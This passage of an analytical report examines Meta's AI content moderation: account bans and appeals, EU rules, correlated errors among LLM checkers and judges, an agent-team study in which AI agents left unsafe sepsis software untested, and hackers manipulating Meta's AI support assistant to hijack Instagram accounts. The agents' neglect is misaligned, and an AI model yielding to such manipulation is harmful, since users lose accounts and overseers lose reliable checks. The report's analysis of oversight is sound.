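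Neumann and colleagues defend human involvement on different grounds, arguing that AI can only look backward. This is too sweeping for the same reason as EPIC's claim that AI cannot find new risks. Still, somebody has to be responsible for deciding what a platform should allow, and a model that follows the policy cannot take that over.

Tonneau and colleagues give the best practical reply to Green's argument. In their simulation, people who reviewed the tweets that a model ranked highest did far better than the model alone. The moderators had a substantive role because they made the decisions, while the model only selected tweets for review. Green's argument is much stronger against reviewers who only confirm decisions that an AI has already made.

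### What makes a human check worth having

The simplest protection against automation bias is to have reviewers judge each case before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. A moderator would read the teacher's caption, look at the photograph and the policy, and record "no violation" before the AI's label appeared. If the label differed, a second person could take the case. Reviewing from scratch takes longer than approving a label, so a platform might reserve this method for audit samples, severe cases and disabled accounts.

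Reviewers also need information they can check. Explanations can make people rely more on an AI, but they help when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) found that people who saw an LLM's explanations agreed more with its labels, and it warns that users may skip an explanation that takes too much effort to verify. A moderator can easily compare "The caption criticizes whoever painted this" with the post, but "Confidence: 92%" gives them nothing to look for. In many cases, the most useful information will be the account's recent posts and the exact rule in question.

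Moderators need more time per post when AI handles the easy ones. Suppose a moderator reviews 200 posts a day, of which 180 take 30 seconds each and 20 take five minutes each. That adds up to just over three hours. If AI takes over the easy posts and the moderator gets 200 hard ones, they will need almost 17 hours. In an eight-hour day without breaks, they can review only 96. If the company keeps the old target of 200, its moderators will have to guess or accept the AI's answer.

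Practice has to be regular, because the effect of a warning fades quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes without any visible sign. Right after the agent had obviously failed a task, they caught and fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the difference is large. People also often remained confident after missing a defect. A yearly training day will not keep moderators alert, but planting known errors throughout each week's work might, especially if moderators soon learn which ones they missed.

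None of this helps if the reviewer has no power to act. A moderator who restores one teacher's account should be able to send the case to the people who run the model, and they should be able to pause that kind of removal while they investigate. The employees who objected to Meta's romantic chatbots knew whom to tell, though Zuckerberg reportedly largely ignored them. An employee who now finds a fault in the moderation system may discover that the team responsible for it is gone.

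## Appeals against automated decisions

Because users know what they posted and why, they can find faults that a platform's staff miss. Suppose Meta disables a teacher's account because she posted a photo of racist graffiti. If she appeals, she may get the account back, and Meta may learn that its system misreads posts like hers.

### From notice to restoration

| Step | What happens | Who decides, as far as Meta has disclosed |
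|---|---|---|
| Disabling | The account collects too many strikes, or commits one very serious violation | A system counts strikes; for a single violation, sometimes AI and sometimes a person |
| Notice | Meta tells the user that the account is gone, with or without a reason | Not disclosed |
| Appeal | The user asks for another review | The user |
| Second review | Meta confirms or reverses the ban | A person makes the final decision, according to Meta; press reports dispute this |
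| Outside body | A European dispute body can hear the case; the Oversight Board hears only account cases that Meta refers | People outside Meta |
| Restoration | Meta reopens the account | Not disclosed |

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* describes two routes to a ban. On the first, Meta disables an account when it reaches a set number of strikes, which expire after a year. On the second, which the board calls "one and done", Meta disables an account for a single egregious violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. A mistaken decision usually adds one strike on the first route but disables the account on the second.

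The notice may not tell the user enough to contest the decision. A teacher who knew that she was accused of hate speech, for example, could point to her caption. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. Meta told her only that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that draws on Canadian news reports. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed for good. Mackenzie Blake, a student in Maryland, asked what she had done wrong and was refused an answer for privacy and security reasons, according to WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?*.

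In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's complaint system did not let users explain why they were appealing or supply evidence, according to Știrile ProTV's *Facebook schimbă regulile de moderare*. The second reviewer, whether a person or an automated system, therefore saw mostly what the first had seen.

Meta has promised to add a text box and let European users attach up to three files. The Commission made the promise legally binding on November 30, 2026, and Meta has four months to carry it out. Gândul's *După aproape 3 ani de război cu Facebook, Comisia Europeană se laudă* (2026) mocked the result and asked who guarantees that anyone will examine the files. The Romanian newspaper has its own grievance against Meta, which suspended the paper's Facebook page, with over a million followers, in February 2026. Meta reopened the page about two and a half months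 later, after the paper had campaigned publicly and complained to the Romanian authorities.

A text box where users can explain their appeal is useful even when the reviewer is an AI, because they may provide a new fact, such as "hackers took over my account on Tuesday". Real offenders will make the same claim, so the reviewer also needs login records or some other way to check it.

Outside the European Union, a user whose appeal fails has few formal options. The Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but it has no mandate to accept appeals about accounts, as board member McConnell explains in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. People have tried consumer protection agencies, Meta's paid support service and messages to Meta staff on LinkedIn. A Meta employee quoted by Știrile ProTV said that even users who know somebody at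 the company now struggle to reach a person who can help.

Users who get an account back can lose it again. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which retells a New York Times investigation, describes an influencer who regained an account, lost it again days later over copyright, and then regained it once more.

### What a company can learn from appeals

A platform that judges its accuracy by successful appeals is measuring three things at once. If we ignore rightly banned users who talk their way back in,

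successful appeals ÷ accounts disabled = error rate × share of wronged users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

Suppose a platform disables 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of them wrongly. If 40% of the wrongly banned users appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the platform restores 1,000 accounts. An error rate based on successful appeals would be 1%, although the actual rate is 5%.

Now suppose the company gives the second review to the same model that made the bans, and the model detects only one in twenty of its own mistakes. The company restores only 100 accounts. The apparent error rate falls tenfold, to 0.1%, because the appeal process misses more mistakes, even though the bans are as inaccurate as before.

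The share of users who appeal is also hard to know. McConnell writes that users are often unable to appeal, or find the process opaque or impractical. Others give up, and people who hardly used their accounts may not bother. Someone whose income depends on Instagram will try much harder, so a company learns more from appeals about its mistakes with businesses than about those with casual users. A low success rate is ambiguous too, since people the platform rightly banned also appeal.

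Appeals can reveal violations that a platform left up, because people who report a post can contest a decision to keep it. In September 2026 the board ordered Meta to remove a manipulated video that ridiculed a Muslim activist using footage of a television interview in which she discussed menstrual health education. Meta had automatically closed both a report about the video and the later appeal, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026).

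The reasons users give for appealing could be more useful than the totals. The Oversight Board suggests letting people tag an appeal with an exception that might apply, such as satire or news reporting. In the earlier example, the bans of 500 teachers were too few to affect the overall error rate. If 200 of the teachers appealed and ticked "I was condemning it", an engineer who sorted appeals by rule and tag could find the pattern within a day. To learn about users who never appealed, the company would still need people to check a random sample of their accounts.

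### The board's first decision on a disabled account

In June 2026, the Oversight Board issued its first decision on a permanently disabled account. Meta had chosen the case and referred it in January. According to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the referral included five Instagram posts made between December 2024 and July 2025, which the company found difficult because they involved conflicts between safety, free expression and dignity.

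The account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of the posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third used a sexual insult against her. Another aimed an anti-gay slur at politicians. The last showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport and called for their deportation, alleging that they belonged to a religious minority.

Meta did not review either bullseye promptly. The journalist complained to employees she knew, who twice escalated her complaints to internal teams. After the first escalation, Meta removed the sexual insult and added a strike. It identified the threats and disabled the account only after the second, when the account was close to the strike limit but had not reached it. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the restrictions only stopped it from broadcasting live.

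The Oversight Board agreed with the ban and with the removal of all five posts. It was much more critical of how Meta had got there:

- **The target of the threats.** The delay exposed the journalist to "intolerable risk for a prolonged period". A user without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse.
- **The account holder.** Faster action might have given him more chances to understand the rules and change his behavior.
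- **The rules.** Meta's explanations are scattered and partly contradictory. One page puts a 30-day restriction at five strikes and another at ten.
- **The penalties.** Instagram has no temporary suspension between a ban on live broadcasts and the loss of the account. Many users never broadcast live, so the lighter penalty may mean nothing to them.
- **The reviewers' discretion.** Meta has no clear framework for deciding when a safety risk is serious enough for a permanent ban, so two reviewers could reach different results on the same facts.

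The threats stayed up even after the first escalation, which went to internal teams, so the case is good evidence that Meta's ways of reporting and escalating threats failed. It is weak evidence about AI in particular, because the decision does not establish whether software or people initially overlooked the threats, and the posts predate Meta's wider use of AI in 2026.

### What commenters alleged, and what the board proposed

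More than 750 public comments met the Oversight Board's terms for submission. Most came from people who had lost their own accounts and either did not understand why or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said that hackers had used their accounts, that they could not appeal, or that no person seemed to have been involved, even in the appeal. One comment in the board's *Public Comments Portal* alleges that appeals are "often auto-denied with no meaningful review".

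These are allegations, and the board described many of the accounts of near-instant refusals as anecdotal. Its ruling concerned one user, whose ban was justified. Satisfied users had no reason to write in, so the comments don't show how common wrongful bans are. But hundreds of similar stories from around the world are a good reason to investigate, and the board wrote its principles mainly in response to them.

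According to those principles, a platform should tell users what part automation played in the review and the penalty. It should also let them see the reasons and appeal even after they lose the account. An appeal is not effective if the company runs "the same decision through the same automated process" with the same inputs. AI should make reviews more accurate and take users' written explanations into account. Human reviewers should have priority in "edge cases", especially permanent bans for a single violation.

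That last principle requires less than many users want, which is human review of every permanent ban. It also doesn't specify who identifies edge cases. If a model does so based on its own confidence, it won't flag an innocent family photograph that it confidently classifies as abuse. For bans imposed after a single violation, a safer rule would be to send the case to a person whenever the user denies the accusation and gives a reason that someone can check.

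Outsiders would also need records to tell whether a platform followed any such rule. Beers, in *Public Comments Portal*, asked Meta to keep an audit trail showing what triggered each action, whether it came from a model or a fixed rule, whether a person reviewed it, and why a permanent ban was necessary. This would take little extra work, since the system already produces most of the information.

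Meta welcomed the decision in June and promised an update, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. WMAR-2 News reported that the company had 60 days to respond formally to the board's recommendations. But because the case was a pilot, the decision contains guiding principles rather than formal recommendations that Meta could accept or reject. The board expects to make recommendations in later account cases.

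The next such case could be one the Oversight Board announced on December 2, 2026. The Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organization. The account's name contained a racial slur, and it had posted nothing else. Two users reported it, and a human reviewer decided that the picture broke the rules. Meta then removed the picture, added a severe strike and disabled the account in February. The announcement does not make clear whether the reviewer also chose the penalty or it followed automatically from the strike.

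The user in this case never appealed, so if the reviewer had been wrong, Meta's appeal figures would not have shown the mistake. Meta referred both of the account bans that the board has considered so far, and people took part in both decisions to ban. Most commenters described a different kind of case, in which a user disputes an accusation and cannot find anyone to answer.

Meta's Oversight Board can choose from cases that users bring about posts. In October 2026 it criticized Meta for removing content linked to the "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump and to a Brazilian election. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

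### The bans for alleged child exploitation

Since 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users have reported that Meta banned them for child sexual exploitation they had nothing to do with. Those who spoke to reporters include a gym owner, a teacher, a private tutor and a high school senior who had posted her artwork. In Boston 25's *‘More than devastating’*, a great-grandmother suspected that a family photograph with her first great-grandchild had led to her ban, and a restaurant owner suspected a video of her young staff with the words "love these kids". Meta did not tell either of them what content had prompted the ban.

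Meta apologized to a Maryland family and told them "We got this wrong", but only after a television station stepped in, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*. It restored other accounts, including Blake's, after journalists asked about them. Meta would be unlikely to restore an account if it still believed the owner was exploiting children, though restoring one is not quite an admission of error.

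The number of wrongful bans is unknown. A petition against Meta's account bans had nearly 56,000 signatures in January 2026 and later passed 65,000, but people can sign it without having lost an account. Massachusetts recorded more than 300 complaints about Meta in 2025, but these covered all subjects. McConnell says Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for good reasons. If it disabled two billion and one ban in 10,000 was wrong, 200,000 users would have a justified complaint.

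Some of the people banned may not have posted the violating content themselves. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, before the accounts were banned over alleged exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, removing it was correct, and checking the posts again would only confirm the violation. To identify a wrongful ban, a reviewer would have to find out who controlled the accounts at the time.

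A false accusation of child exploitation does more harm than an ordinary ban. Meta warns users that it reports child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. In a New Mexico trial over child safety, an investigator testified that Meta's use of AI was flooding investigators with false claims, which takes time away from finding real abusers. But Meta was also accused in that trial of doing too little to protect children, and leaving a real offender online during a review could be disastrous. A temporary suspension would protect children during the review without deleting an innocent user's account. The Oversight Board also favors time-limited suspensions in some serious cases, though it was discussing safety threats in general.

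### Does AI decide the appeals?

In March 2026 Meta said that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In July the New York Times reported that AI was increasingly handling appeals as well as bans. Constantin attributes both uses of AI to Meta's March announcement. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a fuller summary in Chinese, attributes only the plan for bans and removals to Meta and presents the claim about appeals as the newspaper's own finding. The Chinese summary is more consistent with Meta's announcement.

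Users who say that no person reviewed their appeals mainly cite how quickly they were refused. Eric Cunningham, a teacher in Chicago whose appeal failed within minutes, told CBS News that it "was clearly not done by a person" (*More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*). Speed alone doesn't prove this, because a moderator can make a decision in a minute. Automation is still the more plausible explanation, because an appeal is unlikely to reach a moderator almost at once at a company with long queues and shrinking teams.

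Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. She waited a week before Meta rejected her appeal over alleged fraud. "You cannot request another review of this decision," the company wrote. Meta sent the same sentence to a high school senior in Maryland. If such a refusal is the last step, a person should have made it, by Meta's own account.

A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that the company's older AI tools had banned all five of the accounts the Times had asked about. If so, these cases are poor evidence against the newer models, but they are still wrongful automated bans. His answer did not address who rejected the users' appeals. When CBS News asked about the appeal process, a Meta spokesperson offered to look into a list of accounts but did not answer the question.

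Meta's promise is compatible with users getting little human review. The company may still be introducing that review, a person may approve an AI recommendation in a few seconds, or AI may reject most appeals early and send only a few to people. Meta's systems automatically closed the appeal about the activist's video, so they can end an appeal without a person, though that case was about a post and not an account. The company could show how much human review users get by publishing how many appeals against disabled accounts a person opened, how long each took and how many succeeded.

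### The European rule on automated complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act gives Europeans at least six months to complain to a platform about a decision on their content or account. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Article 17 requires the platform to give reasons for a restriction and to disclose any use of automation in the decision.

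The law is less clear about how much human work it requires. Article 20(6) would plainly forbid a system that rejects complaints by itself, but it does not set a minimum time per case or require the reviewer to reach a view before seeing the AI's answer. A platform could argue that it complies if a person approves each AI recommendation with one click, even though automation bias would make such a check nearly worthless. A regulator could reply that the person must be able to change the result in practice.

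The Hansons ran their business from Portugal, so the rule should have covered their appeal. Meta's November commitments do not resolve whether it follows the rule, because the part about complaints concerns Article 20(3), which covers how easily users can submit complaints. Observator News' *Acord cu Comisia Europeană* reports that other proceedings against Meta continue. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual sales.

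A European user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. Article 21 requires these bodies to be independent of the platforms and to charge users little or nothing. They normally have 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, but it does not have to follow the decision. The Hansons could therefore have gone to such a body even after Meta told them no further review was possible.

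Each year these bodies must report how many disputes they received and how they resolved them. The overturn rate is the share of disputes in which a body disagrees with the platform, and it depends heavily on which disputes the body counts. Suppose a body receives 1,000 disputes, of which 400 fall outside its remit. The platform reverses its decision in 150 of the other 600 before any ruling. The body rules on the remaining 450 and sides with the user in 200, including 80 by default because the platform never sent the content.

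| What the body counts | Overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Rulings for the user, out of all disputes received | 20% |
| Rulings for the user, without defaults | 32% (120 of 370) |
| Rulings for the user, out of all rulings | 44% (200 of 450) |
| Rulings for the user and early reversals, out of disputes within its remit | 58% (350 of 600) |

None of these figures is the platform's error rate. People who bring disputes know the body exists and feel strongly enough to use it, and many probably have better cases than the average user. But those with the best cases may be missing if the platform has already restored their accounts. The figures will also include few cases from languages and countries where few people have heard of the bodies.

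The 200 rulings are still valuable because someone outside the company has examined each case. They can also be compared with the platform's own numbers. Meta's European transparency reports give account restrictions, and the reasons for them, for each member state. If half of a body's rulings against Meta concerned one type of ban that makes up only 2% of all restrictions, Meta would know to examine that type of ban first.

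## What changes when several checks are automated at once

Dispute bodies outside a platform can find mistakes that the platform's own checks miss, partly because different people look at the case differently. Having several checks inside a company is useful for the same reason, since one may catch what another misses. If a platform automates them all in a similar way, it can lose much of this benefit even if the number of checks stays the same.

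### Three checks and 100 flaws

Suppose 100 serious flaws, such as dangerous product features or posts containing real threats, each go through three checks. One check misses 20% of them, another 30% and another 50%. These numbers are only illustrative. If the misses are independent, a flaw that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The number that pass all three is then

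100 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3

Now suppose 10 of the flaws are of a kind that every check misses, such as threats in new slang, while each check's overall miss rate stays the same. The best check still misses 20 flaws, but these are the 10 shared ones and only 10 of the other 90. The other two checks miss 20 and 40 of the 90. If those remaining misses are independent, the total is

10 + 90 × (10/90) × (20/90) × (40/90) ≈ 11

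Almost four times as many flaws reach users. The checks' individual accuracy figures would not show the increase, because the miss rates are still 20%, 30% and 50%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several checks miss the same problem.

| Situation | Miss rates | Flaws that pass every check |
|---|---|---|
| No shared blind spot | 20%, 30%, 50% | 3 |
| 10 shared flaws | 20%, 30%, 50% | 11.0 |
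| 10 shared flaws, and a fourth check | 20%, 30%, 50%, 30% | 10.2 |
| 10 shared flaws, and every check more accurate | 15%, 25%, 40% | 10.3 |

If checks share a blind spot, adding a fourth or making each one more accurate hardly helps. This is a problem for a company that replaces its checks one at a time. Meta has promised to switch to AI enforcement only where a system outperforms the existing ones in its tests. In the example, a company could replace three independent checks with more accurate ones that share a blind spot, each of which passes such a test, and let through more than three times as many flaws. To detect the increase, it would have to send the same flaws through all three checks and count how many get past the last one.

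### How checks come to share a blind spot

Using one model for several jobs is the most obvious cause. According to The Decoder, Meta's switch from Gemini to Muse Spark covered user support as well as moderation. Protti does not name the model that does the first pass in risk review. If one model did all three jobs, it could make the same misjudgment three times. In the Catch-up example, a model that reads "Everyone agrees that Sam lied" as harmless news could miss the problem when scanning the design, moderating the chat, and handling Sam's report.

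Different models can also follow the same bad instructions. If a policy doesn't cover summaries of insults, every model that applies it correctly will allow them, and a better model will do so more consistently. Shared training labels have a similar effect. In the earlier example, reviewers judged photographs of racist graffiti without their captions. A classifier and an LLM trained on those decisions would both remove the teacher's post. If engineers then tested the models on other decisions by the same reviewers, the mistake would count as correct.

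Checks that run one after another can fail together even if they have nothing else in common. The rule check, the technical check and possibly the audit went wrong because they relied on the same wrong answer on Catch-up's form. Similarly, an LLM cannot catch a post that a smaller classifier has already passed as harmless.

The same dependence can distort a test when one model grades another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. When the judge and the other model gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. Judges also underestimated stronger models, because they could not give credit for correct answers to questions they had got wrong. A platform that uses AI to measure its moderation could therefore overestimate a weak model.

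Human review protects against this partly by producing new labels, which can train a model or expose its mistakes. But LLMs had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review by June 2026. Suppose moderators review 200 posts a day in a language with few users, and the company cuts that by 90%. Collecting 1,000 new labels would take 50 days instead of five, and the slang might have changed by then. The labels would also be less representative, because a model would have chosen most of the posts that people still see. If moderators saw the AI's answer first, they would sometimes copy it.

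AI labels can replace only some human labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. A platform that needs 30,000 human labels to measure a rare failure would still need at least 15,000 with such a judge.

Companies also lose staff who notice patterns across teams. Moderators might see a few more insults in group chats while support staff get a few more complaints about summaries. Neither change would be alarming alone, but somebody who talks to both teams might connect them to Catch-up. Software could make that connection too, if someone had thought to combine the two sets of data.

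### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors mostly on exam questions and in tests where models judge other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used two public leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, which had 349 models and usually more answer choices, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

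In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but joint errors were 7.7 times as common as they would be if the models' errors were independent. If two models are each wrong in 8% of cases, independent errors would coincide in 0.64% of cases, and 7.7 times that is about 4.9%. The second model would then repeat about 60% of the first model's mistakes, so a platform that used it as a check would catch only about 40% of them, even though the second model is right 92% of the time.

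Choosing models from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. The average correlation, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three versions of Gemini. It was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This does not mean that platforms should prefer weaker models. The small ones that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong 34% of the time, with an average correlation of 0.20. For two models with the same error rate p and correlation r,

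share of cases where both are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

By this calculation, two of the small models fail together about 16% of the time, compared with about 5% for two of the leading ones. Better models therefore fail together less often, but each catches a smaller share of the other's mistakes.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and calculated how many independent votes their answers were worth:

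effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the models had voted independently. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, so a platform that treats unanimous answers as certain could make many confident mistakes.

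In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote could not identify which one. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

A different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with Jev, one of the models from the October benchmark that return only a choice or a score. The LLMs repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when given more compute. Passing cases between the two kinds of model brought only small gains. A platform that uses a fast decision model first and an LLM for doubtful cases might get less protection than it expects.

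None of these studies tested a platform's actual checks, and many of their questions are harder than ordinary moderation. In some tests, people disagreed about the right answer. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people, so when all nine models differed from it, they may sometimes have read an ambiguous sentence reasonably. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the labels barely changed their results, but a consistent mistake by the labelers would make good models seem to share an error. The exact figures may not carry over to moderation, but a platform should test whether its models' errors are independent rather than assume they are.

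### When each check leaves the problem to another

Checks can also fail together when each could find a problem but none looks for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in groups of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. A single agent, or a team of nine using the same model, had to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

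The instructions called for software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept costs below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the average detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams of agents than for software written by a single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, an older model, the difference was about one point.

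Across five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and when they did discover that it missed patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. The gap shrank to about four points when Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

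The study did not include platforms. Its closest task was a small news recommender, for which the agents had only 359 articles to train on and no real users. Teams also did 3 to 17 points worse on this task, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. The study tested only Anthropic's models, and another LLM read the transcripts to judge who had ignored or passed on a problem.

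Even so, the mechanism is plausible for automated checks on a platform. One system can compare Catch-up's form with the rules and another can verify the notice and the off switch, both without error, but neither is assigned to try Catch-up in a realistic chat. More capable models won't help if the company gives each one a narrow task and nobody asks whether the whole product is safe.

### The takeovers of Instagram accounts

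In 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support tool to take over thousands of Instagram accounts. Meta had previewed a support assistant in December 2025 and launched it widely in March 2026, announcing the launch in the same post as its plans for AI content enforcement. Meta wanted the assistant to solve account problems from start to finish, which included resetting passwords, taking reports about scams and impostors, and explaining how to appeal. Its help for people locked out of their accounts began with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

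The recovery system did not properly confirm that the person asking for a password reset owned the account. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, hackers could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

The sources disagree about when hackers found the flaw. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) page dates the breach to April 17 and Meta's discovery of it to May 31, more than six weeks later. Isaac and Tan (2026) write in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* that hackers discovered the flaw in May, which is too late if the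 official notice's date is right.

Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the breach, and a spokesman announced on June 1 that the company had resolved the problem. But more users reported losing their accounts the next day, and members of hackers' Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The users' reports do not prove that Meta's fix had failed, because some users may have been late to notice an earlier takeover and others may have lost their accounts in some other way.

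Hackers evidently noticed the flaw first. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions for exploiting it began to spread on several Telegram channels on May 31, the day Meta says it discovered the flaw. Security researchers publicized the problem that weekend, after hackers had defaced the dormant Instagram account of the Obama White House. Meta does not explain in its letter how it found the flaw. The timing suggests that public attention played a part, though Meta's own monitoring may have caught the problem.

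According to the internal Meta documents that Isaac and Tan describe, about 34,000 accounts were affected. Hackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the user names of more than 3,500. Meta told Maine that the total was 20,225 people. The company describes its figures as an upper limit, because the real owners may have used the tool to get into some of the accounts.

Meta blames a bug in a separate piece of code and says the AI tool worked as intended. This may well be true, and similar coding errors undermined Messenger Kids years earlier. But a tool that can reset passwords is only as safe as the identity check behind it. If one team tests the conversation and another tests the identity check, both may miss a fault in how the two work together. Cybersecurity experts quoted in Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness* saw a wider problem in giving so much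 authority over account recovery to AI systems that people can still manipulate.

Another safeguard might have limited the damage. In its March announcement, Meta described an AI system that had prevented an account takeover by detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits. Meta has not said whether this system covered the hijacked accounts or how many other takeovers it stopped. The system might have treated a password reset through Meta's own support tool as legitimate, in which case one automated check would have relied on the result of another.

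The owners' complaints could have been a further check, but people who had lost accounts said they could not reach a human, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. For many of them, the obvious place to get help was the same support system that had given the hackers access.

It is unknown whether Meta's automated risk review examined the support assistant before launch. Protti wrote in March that teams complete a risk review before any new feature appears and that AI usually does the first pass, but did not mention the assistant. Meta's letter doesn't discuss the assistant's review either. A person, an AI system or both may have assessed it, so the takeovers are not evidence for or against automated risk review.

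The role of staff cuts is also uncertain. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* mentions unconfirmed reports that layoffs and transfers had shrunk Instagram's trust and safety division by 60%. Meta's companywide layoffs came on May 20, more than a month after the date it gives for the start of the breach, so they did not cause the flaw. The layoffs could still have made the takeovers harder to notice in the last days of May.

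### The case for automating the checks anyway

People can make the same mistake together too. As Krebs on Security notes, hackers also trick human support staff into giving them access to other people's accounts. Staff from several professions all approved Meta's rules on romantic chatbots. A fair comparison is between automated checks and the human checks they replace, which were never fully independent.

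The available figures suggest that people's errors overlap less than models' errors. By Kohli's measure, people's answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the test, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models that forecast future events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Both comparisons probably overstate how independent a platform's reviewers are. Kohli took the correct answers from a human majority, and forecasters in a crowd can think for themselves, whereas moderators who share a rulebook and a trainer will have more mistakes in common than strangers do.

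A stronger argument for automation is that software can recheck every moderation decision, while people could recheck only a sample. Suppose the first two checks in the example are automated and share a blind spot. About 12 of the 100 flaws get past both, including the 10 that neither can recognize. If a person examines a random 5% of cases and catches 90% of the flaws in them, that person will catch about 0.5 of the 12 on average. An automated third check that examines every case will catch about 1.2, even though it has the same blind spot and misses half of all flaws.

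The automated check stops more flaws directly, but it will never find any of the 10 shared ones. The person will eventually find one, and the company can then correct the software for all similar cases. A small amount of human review is therefore much more valuable if somebody investigates the cause of each mistake. If the person only corrects the case at hand, the company would do better with the automated check.

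One good reason to automate is that a company can apply a correction everywhere at once. After discovering the takeovers, Meta disabled the faulty tool and canceled all the password links the tool had issued, all on the same day. Thousands of support workers in different countries would need much longer to learn a new procedure, and some would forget it. But software also repeats its mistakes, so a method that fools an automated system can keep working until the company finds out, whereas a hacker who fools one support worker may fail with the next.

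Automation can also help people whom human support served badly. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its AI agents had brought about a 30% increase in a year in the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts. The figure does not include the harm from the takeovers, but the benefit is real, since many of those people might otherwise have waited weeks for help or never recovered their accounts.

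### Remedies and their costs

Because models from different companies share so many errors, a platform that wants independent checks has to measure how much the models' errors overlap before choosing which models to use. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring this with a small set of trusted labels. They found that combining six leading models with five small open-weight ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

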